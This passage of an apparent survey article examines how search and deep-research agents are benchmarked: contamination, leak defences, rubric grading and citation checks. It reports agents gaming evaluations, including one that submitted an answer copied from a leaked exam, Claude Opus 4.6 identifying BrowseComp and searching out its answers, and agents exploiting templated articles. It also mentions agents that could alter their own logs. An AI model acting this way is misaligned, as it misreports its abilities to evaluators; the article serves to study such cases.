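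knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names.

Without documents, models scored about 20 F1 with real names and almost zero with invented ones. A single search before answering raised both scores but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively, compared with no search. When the models received all the necessary documents along with distractors, they scored at least as well with invented names as with real ones.

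Prior knowledge therefore seems to help more with finding documents than with understanding them. Some of that advantage may come from the search tool, which uses a language model to index the documents. This comparison isolates the effect of prior knowledge better than deleting evidence does, because the answer is available in both versions and only its familiarity changes.

Kabra and colleagues generate fictional worlds entirely by rules, mainly to train agents. Each world consists of people linked by family and friendship, with one article per person written from a template. A typical question asks for the sister of the friend of Alice's parent, and questions can have up to seven hops. A logic program works out the reference answers, so they follow exactly from the facts of the world.

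The team trained four small models in these worlds and then tested them on both versions of SynthWorlds, with search:

| Model | Before training: real / invented names (F1) | After training: real / invented names (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 / 9.9 | 34.6 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 / 15.6 | 39.1 / 40.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 / 3.8 | 30.8 / 27.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 / 10.3 | 26.7 / 18.3 |

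Every model improved on both versions. The knowledge advantage disappeared for the two Qwen models but changed little for the others. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on real Wikipedia questions instead, its knowledge advantage grew from about 8 points to 11. This suggests that training on familiar facts can teach a model to rely on them, though the researchers had no budget to test larger models.

### What each approach costs

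Questions about recent facts no longer test whether an agent can find answers once models have been trained on those facts. The first *LiveBrowseComp* questions use facts from early 2026, so a model trained later in the year may be able to answer some of them without searching. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74.3% of the questions in FreshQA, an older benchmark, without internet access, even though FreshQA was designed around changing facts.

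Replacing the questions regularly solves this, but the new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so scores are hard to compare over time. Replacement can also be expensive or introduce flawed questions. The human checks behind *LiveBrowseComp* are hard to scale. Zhang and colleagues spent only about $700 to generate around 1,100 questions and plan to replace them every quarter, but a human reviewer rejected about 15% of those that had passed the automatic checks. Wang and colleagues used about 40,000 hours of GPU time and plan annual updates. In their human review, 87.8% of the questions passed every check.

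Kabra and colleagues can generate a new invented world at almost no cost, with no risk that a model has seen it before. But templated articles are much tidier than the web, and agents can exploit this. When the team added clues such as a person's hobby to the training questions, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box instead of breaking it into steps, because the rare details matched the right article directly.

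A test set in an invented world, even a realistic one, excludes prior knowledge that users want the model to have. Someone researching the Saudi market for industrial robots benefits if the model already knows the main manufacturers and which sources to trust. Such a test measures search more cleanly, but may understate how useful the agent would be.

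## What happens when the test itself is on the web?

Researchers usually publish a benchmark's questions and answers so that others can run the same test. An agent with a search tool may therefore find the question it is working on, sometimes with the answer beside it. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named this problem search-time contamination.

An older problem is test material in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. This kind of leak stays in the model whether or not it can search, but it can't affect a benchmark written after the model's training ended. A search-time leak can affect a benchmark of any age, depending on which pages the agent finds in a particular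 run. The makers of a benchmark therefore can't guarantee that it is free of search-time leaks, as *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out, and only the people who run the test can check for them.

### The first measurements

Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three Perplexity agents in May and June 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They looked for leaks from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved any page whose address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, such as "hle". This method misses copies on other sites. It can also raise false alarms, since a Hugging Face page with "athlete" in its address would match "hle".

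The agents retrieved such pages for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one run, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the exam, and submitted the copied answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions for one agent and more than 20 points higher for another. Those questions might have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions leaked, this would change the overall score by only about half a point.

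Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks. When the team limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Newer pages may have contained copies of the questions, useful new information, or both, so this test can't measure the remaining leakage.

### Three levels of leakage

A Hugging Face page may not contain the answer, and many other sites might. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore separate three levels of leakage and detect each one differently:

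- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** The search results include an address that looks like test material, whether or not the agent opens the page. The team matched addresses against a list of dataset sites, exam-preparation sites and benchmark names.
- **Question-context leakage:** A page contains the question's wording, or the passage it came from, but not the answer. The team took the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, and divided its length by that of the question.
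- **Explicit answer leakage:** A page contains both the question and its correct answer. A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looked for long word-for-word matches with the question, paired with the reference answer. Medical facts that merely help with the question don't count, and neither does a similar question about a different patient.

People checked how well the judge detected answer leaks on two benchmarks. About 95% of the leaks it reported on MedQA were real. On part of Medbullets, all the leaks it reported were real, but it missed one leak in six. That miss rate is based on at most 12 leaks, so the true rate could be quite different.

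The team mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch because its full search record is open to inspection. They chose six sets of medical questions because websites often copy exam questions. HLE-149 contains carefully checked biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Questions | Metadata leaked | Answer leaked | Accuracy without metadata leak | Accuracy with metadata leak |
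|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 74.4% | 80.0% |

MedMCQA leaked most. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which many revision sites reproduce.

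### Which leaks help the agent

Accuracy was higher with a metadata leak on four benchmarks and lower on two. One reason for the mixed result is that it is hard to tell from an address what the agent read. The team's list of patterns includes the bare words "test" and "question", so the address of a page about blood tests could count as a leak. Hard questions may also lead to longer searches, which have more chances to return a matching address. That would lower the leaked group's average accuracy even if the leaks did no harm.

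Answer leaks had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. (A step with no working answer counted as wrong.) Some sites list the answer options in a different order, which misled the agent at first, but it often corrected itself within a step or two. By the end of the run it was right on about 95% of these questions.

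Finding the question without its answer didn't reliably help. Accuracy was only 61.7% on the 115 MedMCQA questions where this happened. This group excludes runs where the agent went on to find the answer, and an agent may be more likely to search for a question's exact wording when it is stuck.

### How much do leaks raise a score?

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates performance by up to 4%. This matches a 4-point gap on HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions without a metadata leak. The gap is weak evidence of inflation because the two scores cover different questions. Scores on questions with and without a metadata leak differ by 8.4 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The team detected leaked answers on only three of the 149 questions, so copying those answers could have added at most 2 points.

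A better estimate would compare the same questions with and without the leak, as Han and colleagues did:

inflation = L × (a₁ − a₀)

Here L is the share of questions whose answers leaked, a₁ is the agent's accuracy on those questions, and a₀ is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. For MedMCQA, L is 24.3% and a₁ is 94.9%. The value of a₀ is unknown, but the agent scored 84.7% on the questions whose answers didn't leak. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the others, leaks added roughly 2.5 points to the agent's overall score. Turning on web search raised that score by 14.9 points, so most of the gain probably came from ordinary searching, unless the judge missed many leaks.

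The formula also shows why many leaks can have little effect. The team ran three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions:

| Agent | Answer leaked | Score with search | Score without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 93% | 92% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | 87% | Not available |

Gemini opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 questions. But it could already answer 97 of the 100 without searching, so the leaks could add at most three points to its score. The same leakage rate would matter far more on a harder test. Tongyi's agent scored 15.4% on HLE-149 without search. If 60% of that test's answers leaked and the agent copied them all, its score could rise by about 51 points.

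Gemini's 99% is still hard to interpret. The agent may have reasoned its way to an answer, remembered it or copied it, and the score would be the same in each case. The 97% without search could also reflect remembered answers, because MedQA dates from 2020 and its questions may be in the model's training data.

Valyu draws on selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, which may be why it had no leaks on MedQA. The team then tried it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in that database. The paper's appendix reports contamination on 65 of 100 questions, while its main text gives a rate of 78%. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. If a doctor asks whether a treatment works, a research agent should find the paper that studied it. Angulo and colleagues sensibly suggest that access to the material counts as contamination only if it lets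 the system score well without using the ability being tested.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Han and colleagues recommended testing search agents on benchmarks designed for searching, such as BrowseComp, instead of general exams. But in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, in rare BrowseComp runs, its model Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and obtained the answers. An OECD monitor of AI incidents classifies this as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't.

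In the Perplexity runs, the agents came across leaked answers while researching a question. Here the model identified the benchmark and then searched for its answers. This is harder to prevent, because removing the obvious copies from the search results may not be enough.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the corrected scores. A better detection method flagged three cases in the best single-agent run that the original method had missed. Anthropic marked all three wrong, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent run, the new method flagged 11 cases. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaks blocked, and the agents still answered eight correctly, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

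Of the two corrections, marking an answer wrong assumes that the agent would have failed without the leak, while a new run tests that assumption. If Anthropic had marked all 11 cases wrong, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic flagged nine cases in the best single-agent run and lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

These changes are all smaller than the margin of error on a BrowseComp score, so they change little about our estimate of the models' search ability. But they show that a developer's first check can miss cases, and the corrected scores are only as reliable as the second check.

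### What the defences miss

The simplest defence is a blocklist, which stops the agent from opening certain sites or pages. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published the list it used for Humanity's Last Exam, which has just over 70 entries. The list blocks whole dataset sites and their mirrors, along with web archives, a translation service and code-search tools, which can show copies of pages from elsewhere. It also blocks homework sites, individual papers and single social media posts.

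Such specific entries suggest that the list grew as people found leaks. A blocklist can't include a copy that nobody has noticed, and anyone can post a new one at any time. Blocking all of Hugging Face or a web archive also cuts the agent off from some legitimate sources. Developers who use different blocklists are giving slightly different tests, but publishing the list at least lets other testers use the same one.

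Many benchmarks include a marker string, a unique piece of text that identifies the file as test material. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. But the string doesn't stop an agent from opening a page that contains the questions during a test, and it only works if every copy keeps it. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the string removed. Both benchmarks also required users to request access on Hugging Face, but people with access posted open copies anyway.

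Testers can also review the agent's search logs after a run. Anthropic had another model read every transcript from Opus 4.6's run on Humanity's Last Exam, and people then checked the ones it flagged. An improved version of this process later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Outsiders often can't do this. Wang and colleagues could see only the commercial agents' final answers, summaries and lists of visited pages. An agent that breaks out of its test environment may also be able to alter its logs, so Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately. They don't count telling the model not to look for answers as a control, because it works only if the model obeys.

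A private test set keeps the questions off the web, but they can still leak when someone uses them. A tester who sends them to a company's model may be agreeing to let the company train on them. *TRUCE* (2024) cites an estimate that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks in this way. A search agent may also leak parts of a question by typing them into an outside search engine. Private questions may also come from public sources that the model has already read. Outsiders can't check the reference answers for mistakes, as the public did for Humanity's Last Exam.

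The strongest protection against leaks from the web is a sealed corpus, such as the fixed collection of documents that Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus. An agent can't find a copy of the test if its search tool covers only documents that the testers have checked. Testers need to check the documents because a collection gathered from the web may include a leaked page, and they need to check the rest of the test environment because another file may contain the answer. A sealed corpus also doesn't stop a model from answering from memory, and it is less realistic than searching the live web.

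Readers usually can't tell which of these defences a tester used. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. In 21 of these documents, the tested system could access information outside the model. Eight of the 21 mentioned some control against finding the answers during the run, and only one described a control fully. The coders often disagreed about this item, so the counts are approximate.

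## How are long research reports graded?

A long report has no reference answer to match, so someone has to decide what a good report on the subject would contain. Some benchmarks use another report as the standard. Others use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one task. Still others grade only the individual claims in a report.

### Comparison with a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks whose mix of topics matches that of real user queries. A model searched 96,147 queries to a chatbot with web search, picked out the 44,019 that called for deep research, and sorted them into 22 topics. Specialists with more than five years' experience then wrote new tasks with the same proportion of each topic, half in Chinese and half in English.

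Their quality score, called RACE, takes five steps:

1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and divides the weight among four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and the scorer averages the results.
2. The judge writes criteria for each dimension to suit the task, and gives each one a weight. The weights within a dimension add up to 1.
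3. The judge reads the agent's report alongside a reference report on the same task, and marks both on every criterion.
4. The scorer calculates a weighted total for each report, S = Σ W_d Σ w_dk s_dk. Here W_d is the weight of dimension d, w_dk is the weight of its k-th criterion, and s_dk is the mark.
5. The final score is S_agent/(S_agent + S_reference).

Suppose the four dimensions have weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent's report earns average marks of 7, 6, 9 and 8 out of 10. Its total is 2.1 + 2.4 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 7.1. If the reference earns 8 on every dimension, the final score is 7.1/(7.1 + 8), or 47%.

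A report as good as the reference scores 50%, and one with half the reference's total scores 33%. A perfect report would score 10/18, or 56%, against this reference. Du and colleagues used this relative scale because the judge gave nearly every report high marks when it scored them one at a time.

These are the main results from June 2025:

| System | Overall | Depth | Instruction-following | Approximate share of the reference's total |
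|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 96% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0% | 45.3% | 49.3% | 89% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3% | 39.4% | 46.4% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7% | 37.7% | 45.8% | 69% |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2% | 35.4% | 46.3% | 67% |

The last column undoes the formula by dividing each overall score s by 1 − s, which shows that the differences between agents are larger than they appear from the overall scores. The agents followed instructions about equally well and differed most in depth. The reference reports came from an earlier run of Gemini Deep Research, so Google's agent's reports were compared with its own earlier ones, and we would expect it to score close to 50%.

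*FS-Researcher* (2026) describes a simpler comparison, DeepConsult. The judge compares the agent's report with a baseline report, usually from OpenAI Deep Research, with the two presented in random order. It picks the better report, or declares a tie, on instruction-following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality. The result is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the size of the difference, so an agent that is slightly better every time gets the same perfect record as one that is far better.

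### Scoring against a rubric

Graders who use a rubric don't need a reference report. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, about 26 per prompt. The prompts cover subjects such as business planning, history and consumer advice, and many of the ideas came from online forums. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them and returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made final changes. Models wrote none of the prompts or criteria. The work took more than 2,800 hours, about 28 per prompt. The team calls these contributors experts, meaning people with a strong technical background who worked on subjects they knew, though they weren't necessarily specialists in each topic.

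Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mark a criterion as mandatory, and smaller ones mark it as optional. Negative criteria describe faults, so a report loses points by meeting them. The judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (m = 1), partially (m = 0.5) or not at all (m = 0), and the score is

score = Σ w_i m_i / (sum of the positive weights).

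One prompt asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. The paper shows three of its criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Covers at least five areas of society, such as politics and mental health | +5 |
| Discusses laws or regulation in at least one area | +3 |
| Makes sweeping claims without citations, especially about mental health | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 8. Suppose report A covers five areas and discusses regulation, but makes sweeping claims without citations. It scores (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 50%. Report B covers five areas and supports its claims, but ignores regulation. It scores 5/8 = 62.5%. If we reduce the penalty, the order reverses:

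| Weight of the third criterion | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 50% | 62.5% |
| −2 | 75% | 62.5% |

Report A wins whenever the penalty for unsupported claims is less than the 3 points for discussing regulation. The ranking depends on whether the person who set the weights thinks unsupported claims are worse than a missing topic, and sensible people could disagree about that.

Partial credit can also lower a score. In the paper's example, a report covers the five areas, ignores regulation and makes some unsupported claims. With partial credit, it receives half the penalty for those claims and scores (5 − 2)/8 = 37.5%. All-or-nothing grading counts a partly met criterion as unmet, so the report receives no penalty and scores 62.5%.

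Sharma and colleagues tested three agents in 2025:

| Agent | With partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The gap between the first two is too small to mean much with 101 prompts. On DeepResearch Bench, a score of 50% means that a report is as good as the reference. The team therefore misreads the scale when it also cites the leading systems' scores of below 50% as evidence of "fundamental architectural limitations".

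The largest share of agents' failures came from implicit requirements, which are things a well-informed reader would expect without asking. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention its side effects. Implicit requirements made up 45% to 49% of the failures in tasks that had them, depending on the agent and the grading. Criteria about combining information from several sources made up 25% to 29%, and those about references 12% to 17%. But these are shares of all failures, so a category with more criteria will tend to have a larger share even if agents are no worse at it.

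The paper also reports "sharp drops" on tasks that need long chains of reasoning, but its figures show scores only three to six points lower on the deepest tasks than on the shallowest.

### Rubrics for real requests

*DRACO* (February 2026) starts from users' queries to Perplexity's research agent. The team sampled 1,000 difficult queries from September and October 2025, treating a query as difficult if the user gave the agent's answer a thumbs-down or showed dissatisfaction in a later message. A model removed personal details and rewrote the queries to be clearer and harder. After another filtering step removed unsuitable queries, the team kept 100.

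Rewriting changed the requests a great deal. The task about industrial robots in Saudi Arabia began as a string of phrases about market size, robot adoption, government initiatives and advice for a sales representative, with no country named. The final version specifies Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, lists preferred sources, and asks for the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, named contracts won by Siemens and ABB, and three practical implications for the sales representative. The added detail makes the report easier to grade, but the task no longer tests how an agent handles a vague request. The paper acknowledges that rewriting may over-specify tasks.

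Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, developed the rubrics. One expert drafted each rubric with a model's help, usually in 45 to 60 minutes, and a second expert reviewed it. Perplexity's agent then attempted the task. If the agent scored above 90%, the first expert revised the rubric, which happened for about 45% of tasks. Two more people did a final review.

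Perplexity built the benchmark and its agent came first on it, but parts of the way it was built worked against that agent. The tasks come from requests where Perplexity's users were unhappy with the answer, and the experts revised rubrics on which the agent scored too well. But the topics reflect what Perplexity's users want, which may favor its product.

The criteria cover four dimensions, and each system's score varied widely between them:

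| Dimension | Criteria per task | Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini Deep Research | OpenAI o3 Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | 67.9% | 57.9% | 54.9% | 51.4% |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | 66.0% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 51.4% |
| Presentation | 5.6 | 90.3% | 73.8% | 87.1% | 63.2% |
| Citations | 4.8 | 64.6% | 56.2% | 51.5% | 45.8% |
| Overall | 39.3 | 70.5% | 59.8% | 59.0% | 52.1% |

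All four systems did best on presentation and worst on citations, so a polished report is weak evidence that its facts and sources are sound. Longer reports didn't reliably score higher. Gemini's averaged about 22,000 tokens and Claude Opus 4.6's about 8,000, but their overall scores were less than a point apart. Scores also varied by subject, with the best reaching 90.2% in law but only 62.4% in user-experience design.

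### How much the weights matter

DRACO uses the same formula as ResearchRubrics, except that the judge gives no partial credit and the final score is kept between 0 and 100%. A report can gain at most 20 points for each positive criterion. It usually loses 10 to 25 points for a fault outside medicine, but it can lose 500 for dangerous medical advice. If the positive criteria for a medical task added up to 300 points, a single 500-point penalty would reduce an otherwise perfect report's score to 0. That seems right, since a doctor or patient might act on the report, but the score then doesn't show how good the rest of it was.

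The team also published pass rates, which count every criterion equally and pass a report on a negative criterion if it avoids the fault. All seven systems rank in the same order with and without the weights. Weights also made little difference on DeepResearch Bench, where Du and colleagues found that removing all of them lowered the judge's agreement with people from 71.3% to 71.1% of report pairs.

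Weights have more effect on small groups of tasks. On DRACO's medical tasks, Perplexity's agent had a weighted score of 80.5% with Opus 4.6 and 73.6% with Opus 4.5, although both versions had a pass rate of 79.2%. In law, plain Claude Opus 4.6 beat Perplexity's Opus 4.5 version on the weighted score but had a lower pass rate. The choice of weights can therefore change which agent looks best for a profession, even when the overall ranking is stable.

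### The latest DRACO scores

More recent DRACO scores come from different judges, so they don't form a single ranking. The original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge instead. It also told the model being tested to save its report to a file, and graded only that file. Anthropic plots the scores against cost at each effort level but doesn't state the figures, and it warns that the scores aren't directly comparable with the paper's.

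Steel.dev lists results with different judges on one leaderboard:

| System | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.2% |
| Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 70.5% |
| Perplexity with Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2% |

The DRACO scores of MiniMax M3 and Perplexity's agent can't be soundly compared, though MiniMax M3 appears to be ahead. The two results used different judges, and the choice of judge alone can move a score by about 25 points. MiniMax also ran its own test with its own harness. The leaderboard includes a result from OpenRouter for Claude Fable 5, with a note that it can't be compared with the others. That result used a third judge and only 93 of the 100 tasks.

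### Breaking the answer into checkable claims

Another approach is to grade what the agent found and ignore the prose. Java and colleagues did this in August 2025 with LiveDRBench, which applies their claim-based scoring to 100 tasks in eight categories. In one category, the agent must find research papers that use every dataset on a list. In others, it must determine whether anyone has already explored a research idea, or find all the real-world entities that match a detailed description.

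OpenAI's agent had the highest average F1, 0.55, ahead of agents from Google and Perplexity. An agent that found five of ten relevant papers and added three irrelevant ones would score about the same. This score is easier to interpret than a 55% rubric score because a user can picture what is missing and what is wrong.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) arranges its checks in a tree. Each branch covers one part of the answer and divides into smaller checks. Two settings determine how the checks combine:

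- **Sequential or parallel:** In a sequential group, later checks depend on earlier ones. For example, there is no point in checking a company's address if the agent named the wrong company. Parallel checks are independent.
- **Critical or non-critical:** If a critical check fails, the whole branch fails. A non-critical check affects only part of the credit.

Suppose a user asks for three robot makers with offices in Saudi Arabia and the number of people each employs. The agent names three and gives the right number of employees for each, but one has no Saudi office. A flat list with three checks per company would give the agent 8/9, or 89%. If each company has its own branch and the office is a critical check, the company without one scores zero and the total is 2/3, or 67%. The tree's score is closer to how the user would judge the answer, since the number of employees at an irrelevant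 company doesn't help them.

Before these trees were used, human reviewers rated whether each was clear, complete and true to the task, and had to justify the rating in writing. A mistake in the structure can do more damage than a badly worded criterion in a flat list, because one check wrongly marked as critical can cancel the credit for several correct findings.

Both methods work best when an answer has definite parts. Sharma and colleagues don't count either benchmark as open-ended. A tree can check the three companies, but it is much less useful for judging the quality of the advice to a sales representative.

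### Who should write the criteria?

The benchmarks described so far divide this work between people and models in different ways:

| Benchmark | Criteria per task | Who wrote the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | About 25 | The model judge |
| ResearchRubrics | About 26 | People only |
| DRACO | About 39 | Experts, with a model's help |
| Mind2Web 2 | About 50 | Models, with human review |

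Sharma and colleagues object that DeepResearch Bench is circular. Gemini wrote the criteria, supplied the reference reports and graded the results, and Google's agent ranked first. An agent that organises a subject the way Gemini does would tend to meet more of Gemini's criteria, while an equally good report with a different approach might lose marks. Human review of model-written criteria only partly solves this, because reviewers may accept the model's framing of the subject and miss what the criteria leave out.

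*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reference reports as expert reports, although experts wrote only the tasks. *FS-Researcher* still used Gemini's reports as references and Gemini as the judge in February 2026, and *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) adopted the same scoring method, with Gemini as judge, for its own benchmark.

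Du and colleagues defend their method by pointing to its agreement with human experts. On 50 Chinese tasks, it chose the same report as the experts in 71.3% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other in 68.4%. Agreement fell to 66.6% without a reference report and to 68.3% with fixed criteria instead of task-specific ones, which is good evidence that both features help. But a method can agree with people overall and still favour one agent. The team tested three other judges but no references from another source, so their tests don't rule out this bias, which critics worry about.

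In January 2026 the same researchers released DeepResearch Bench II, which takes its criteria from existing expert reports. Huang and colleagues quote its information recall scores as 39.98 for OpenAI's o3 agent, 39.09 for Gemini 3 Pro's agent and 34.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On the first benchmark, the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had beaten OpenAI's. We would expect this reversal if Gemini's criteria and references had favoured its own agent, but the tasks also changed, and recall is only one aspect of quality. On ResearchRubrics, where people wrote everything, Google's agent still finished slightly ahead of OpenAI's, so the evidence for a large bias is mixed.

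Other teams also take criteria from expert writing. ResearchQA has 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with criteria drawn partly from survey papers and partly from a model's own knowledge. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared 3,079 Chinese financial reports to find what analysts usually cover in each of 99 types of research. Earnings reports, for instance, should answer many of the same questions whichever company they cover. Criteria drawn from many reports depend less on one author's choices than a rubric drawn from a single report.

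Expert reports have drawbacks as standards. They go out of date, and a rubric based on one gives no credit for good points the expert missed. Many are also on the web, so an agent might find the source report and copy its conclusions.

Human-written criteria avoid these problems, but they are expensive, and people overlook things too. *Dr. Bench* (2025), which has 214 expert-built tasks, combines several checks to catch different kinds of failure. Each task has its own rubric and a general rubric for report quality. It also has a list of trustworthy sources, keywords that a focused report should contain, and keywords that suggest the report is off topic.

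Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model could improve human-written criteria by adding detail. When it did, the judge's agreement with people fell by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas adding short examples written by people raised it slightly. They conclude that automated expansion can't replace experts. This is a good reason not to let a model expand a finished rubric, but the study doesn't show how well a model would write one from the start. DRACO's compromise is to have an expert work with a model and other experts review the result. This is cheaper than ResearchRubrics and keeps people responsible for the final wording, but it may still leave some of the model's assumptions in place.

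### Tasks that change with time

A criterion that requires a particular figure can become wrong when someone publishes a newer figure. An agent that reports the latest number of robots in Saudi factories might then lose marks. DRACO's task covers only 2015–2025, which reduces this problem, but statisticians sometimes revise past figures.

LiveResearchBench, from October 2025, uses tasks that need current information from the web. Sharma and colleagues report that models wrote its criteria, people reviewed them, and the leading systems scored below 74%. Criteria for such tasks can require the most recent figure and its date instead of a fixed number, but the judge then needs a current source to check the answer. Java and colleagues designed LiveDRBench so they could easily add new problems as the web changes.

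DR3-Eval gives each task its own sealed collection of documents so that changes to the web don't affect grading. Criteria writers can then confirm that an agent could have found every required fact. On the live web, a report may miss a criterion because a page has disappeared or moved behind a paywall. However, an agent searching a sealed collection can't earn credit for finding a good source that the benchmark's makers didn't know about, and relevant documents may be easier to find, as in BrowseComp-Plus.

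In 2026 some teams tried to make long tasks checkable from beginning to end by using a hundred or more checks per task, as in *From Simple QA to Deep Research* and DRBench Pro. With this many checks, the score depends much less on the judge's general impression of a report. But the checks mainly measure coverage, so without penalties for irrelevant material, an agent could raise its score by including every fact it finds. The sales representative in the Saudi task, who needs three useful recommendations, would have to search for them in such a report.

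## How are a report's citations checked?

A report can cover everything a rubric requires and still cite pages that don't support its claims. Many benchmarks for reports therefore check citations separately, by comparing each claim with the page cited for it.

### From report to verdicts

In DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues use a typical procedure, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

1. The judge splits the report into separate claims and pairs each one with the pages it cites.
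2. If several claims state the same fact and cite the same page, the judge keeps only one of them.
3. A web reader downloads the text of each page.
4. The judge compares the claim with the page and decides whether the page supports it.

The score can depend on how the judge splits the report into claims. Suppose a report states that Saudi factories bought 900 robots in 2024, twice as many as in 2022, and the cited page gives only the 2024 figure. The statement fails if the judge treats it as one claim, but if the judge splits it in two, the 2024 figure passes and the comparison fails. Splitting can also remove necessary context, since "sales doubled that year" doesn't specify which sales or which year. *ResearcherBench* (2025) therefore keeps the passage around each claim for the judge to consult.

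The tester also has to decide which claims a citation covers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) split reports into sentences with an ordinary program instead of a model. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This gives the same result every time, but it may count a source as failing to support sentences unrelated to it.

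Some judges can also give partial credit. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* scores full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1, so the sentence about Saudi robots would score 0.

### Precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that are supported by the sources they cite, leaving out sentences that need no citation. Here is an invented report with five claims:

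| Claim | Citations | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five citations support their claim, so precision is 80%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. If the agent adds five more citations to claims 4 and 5, and only one of the new citations supports its claim, recall rises to 80% but precision falls to 50%. An agent can therefore improve one score while lowering the other.

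Researchers began applying these measures to AI-written answers in 2023. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes two results from that year. In one study, even the best models lacked complete support for their statements half the time. An audit of AI search engines found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

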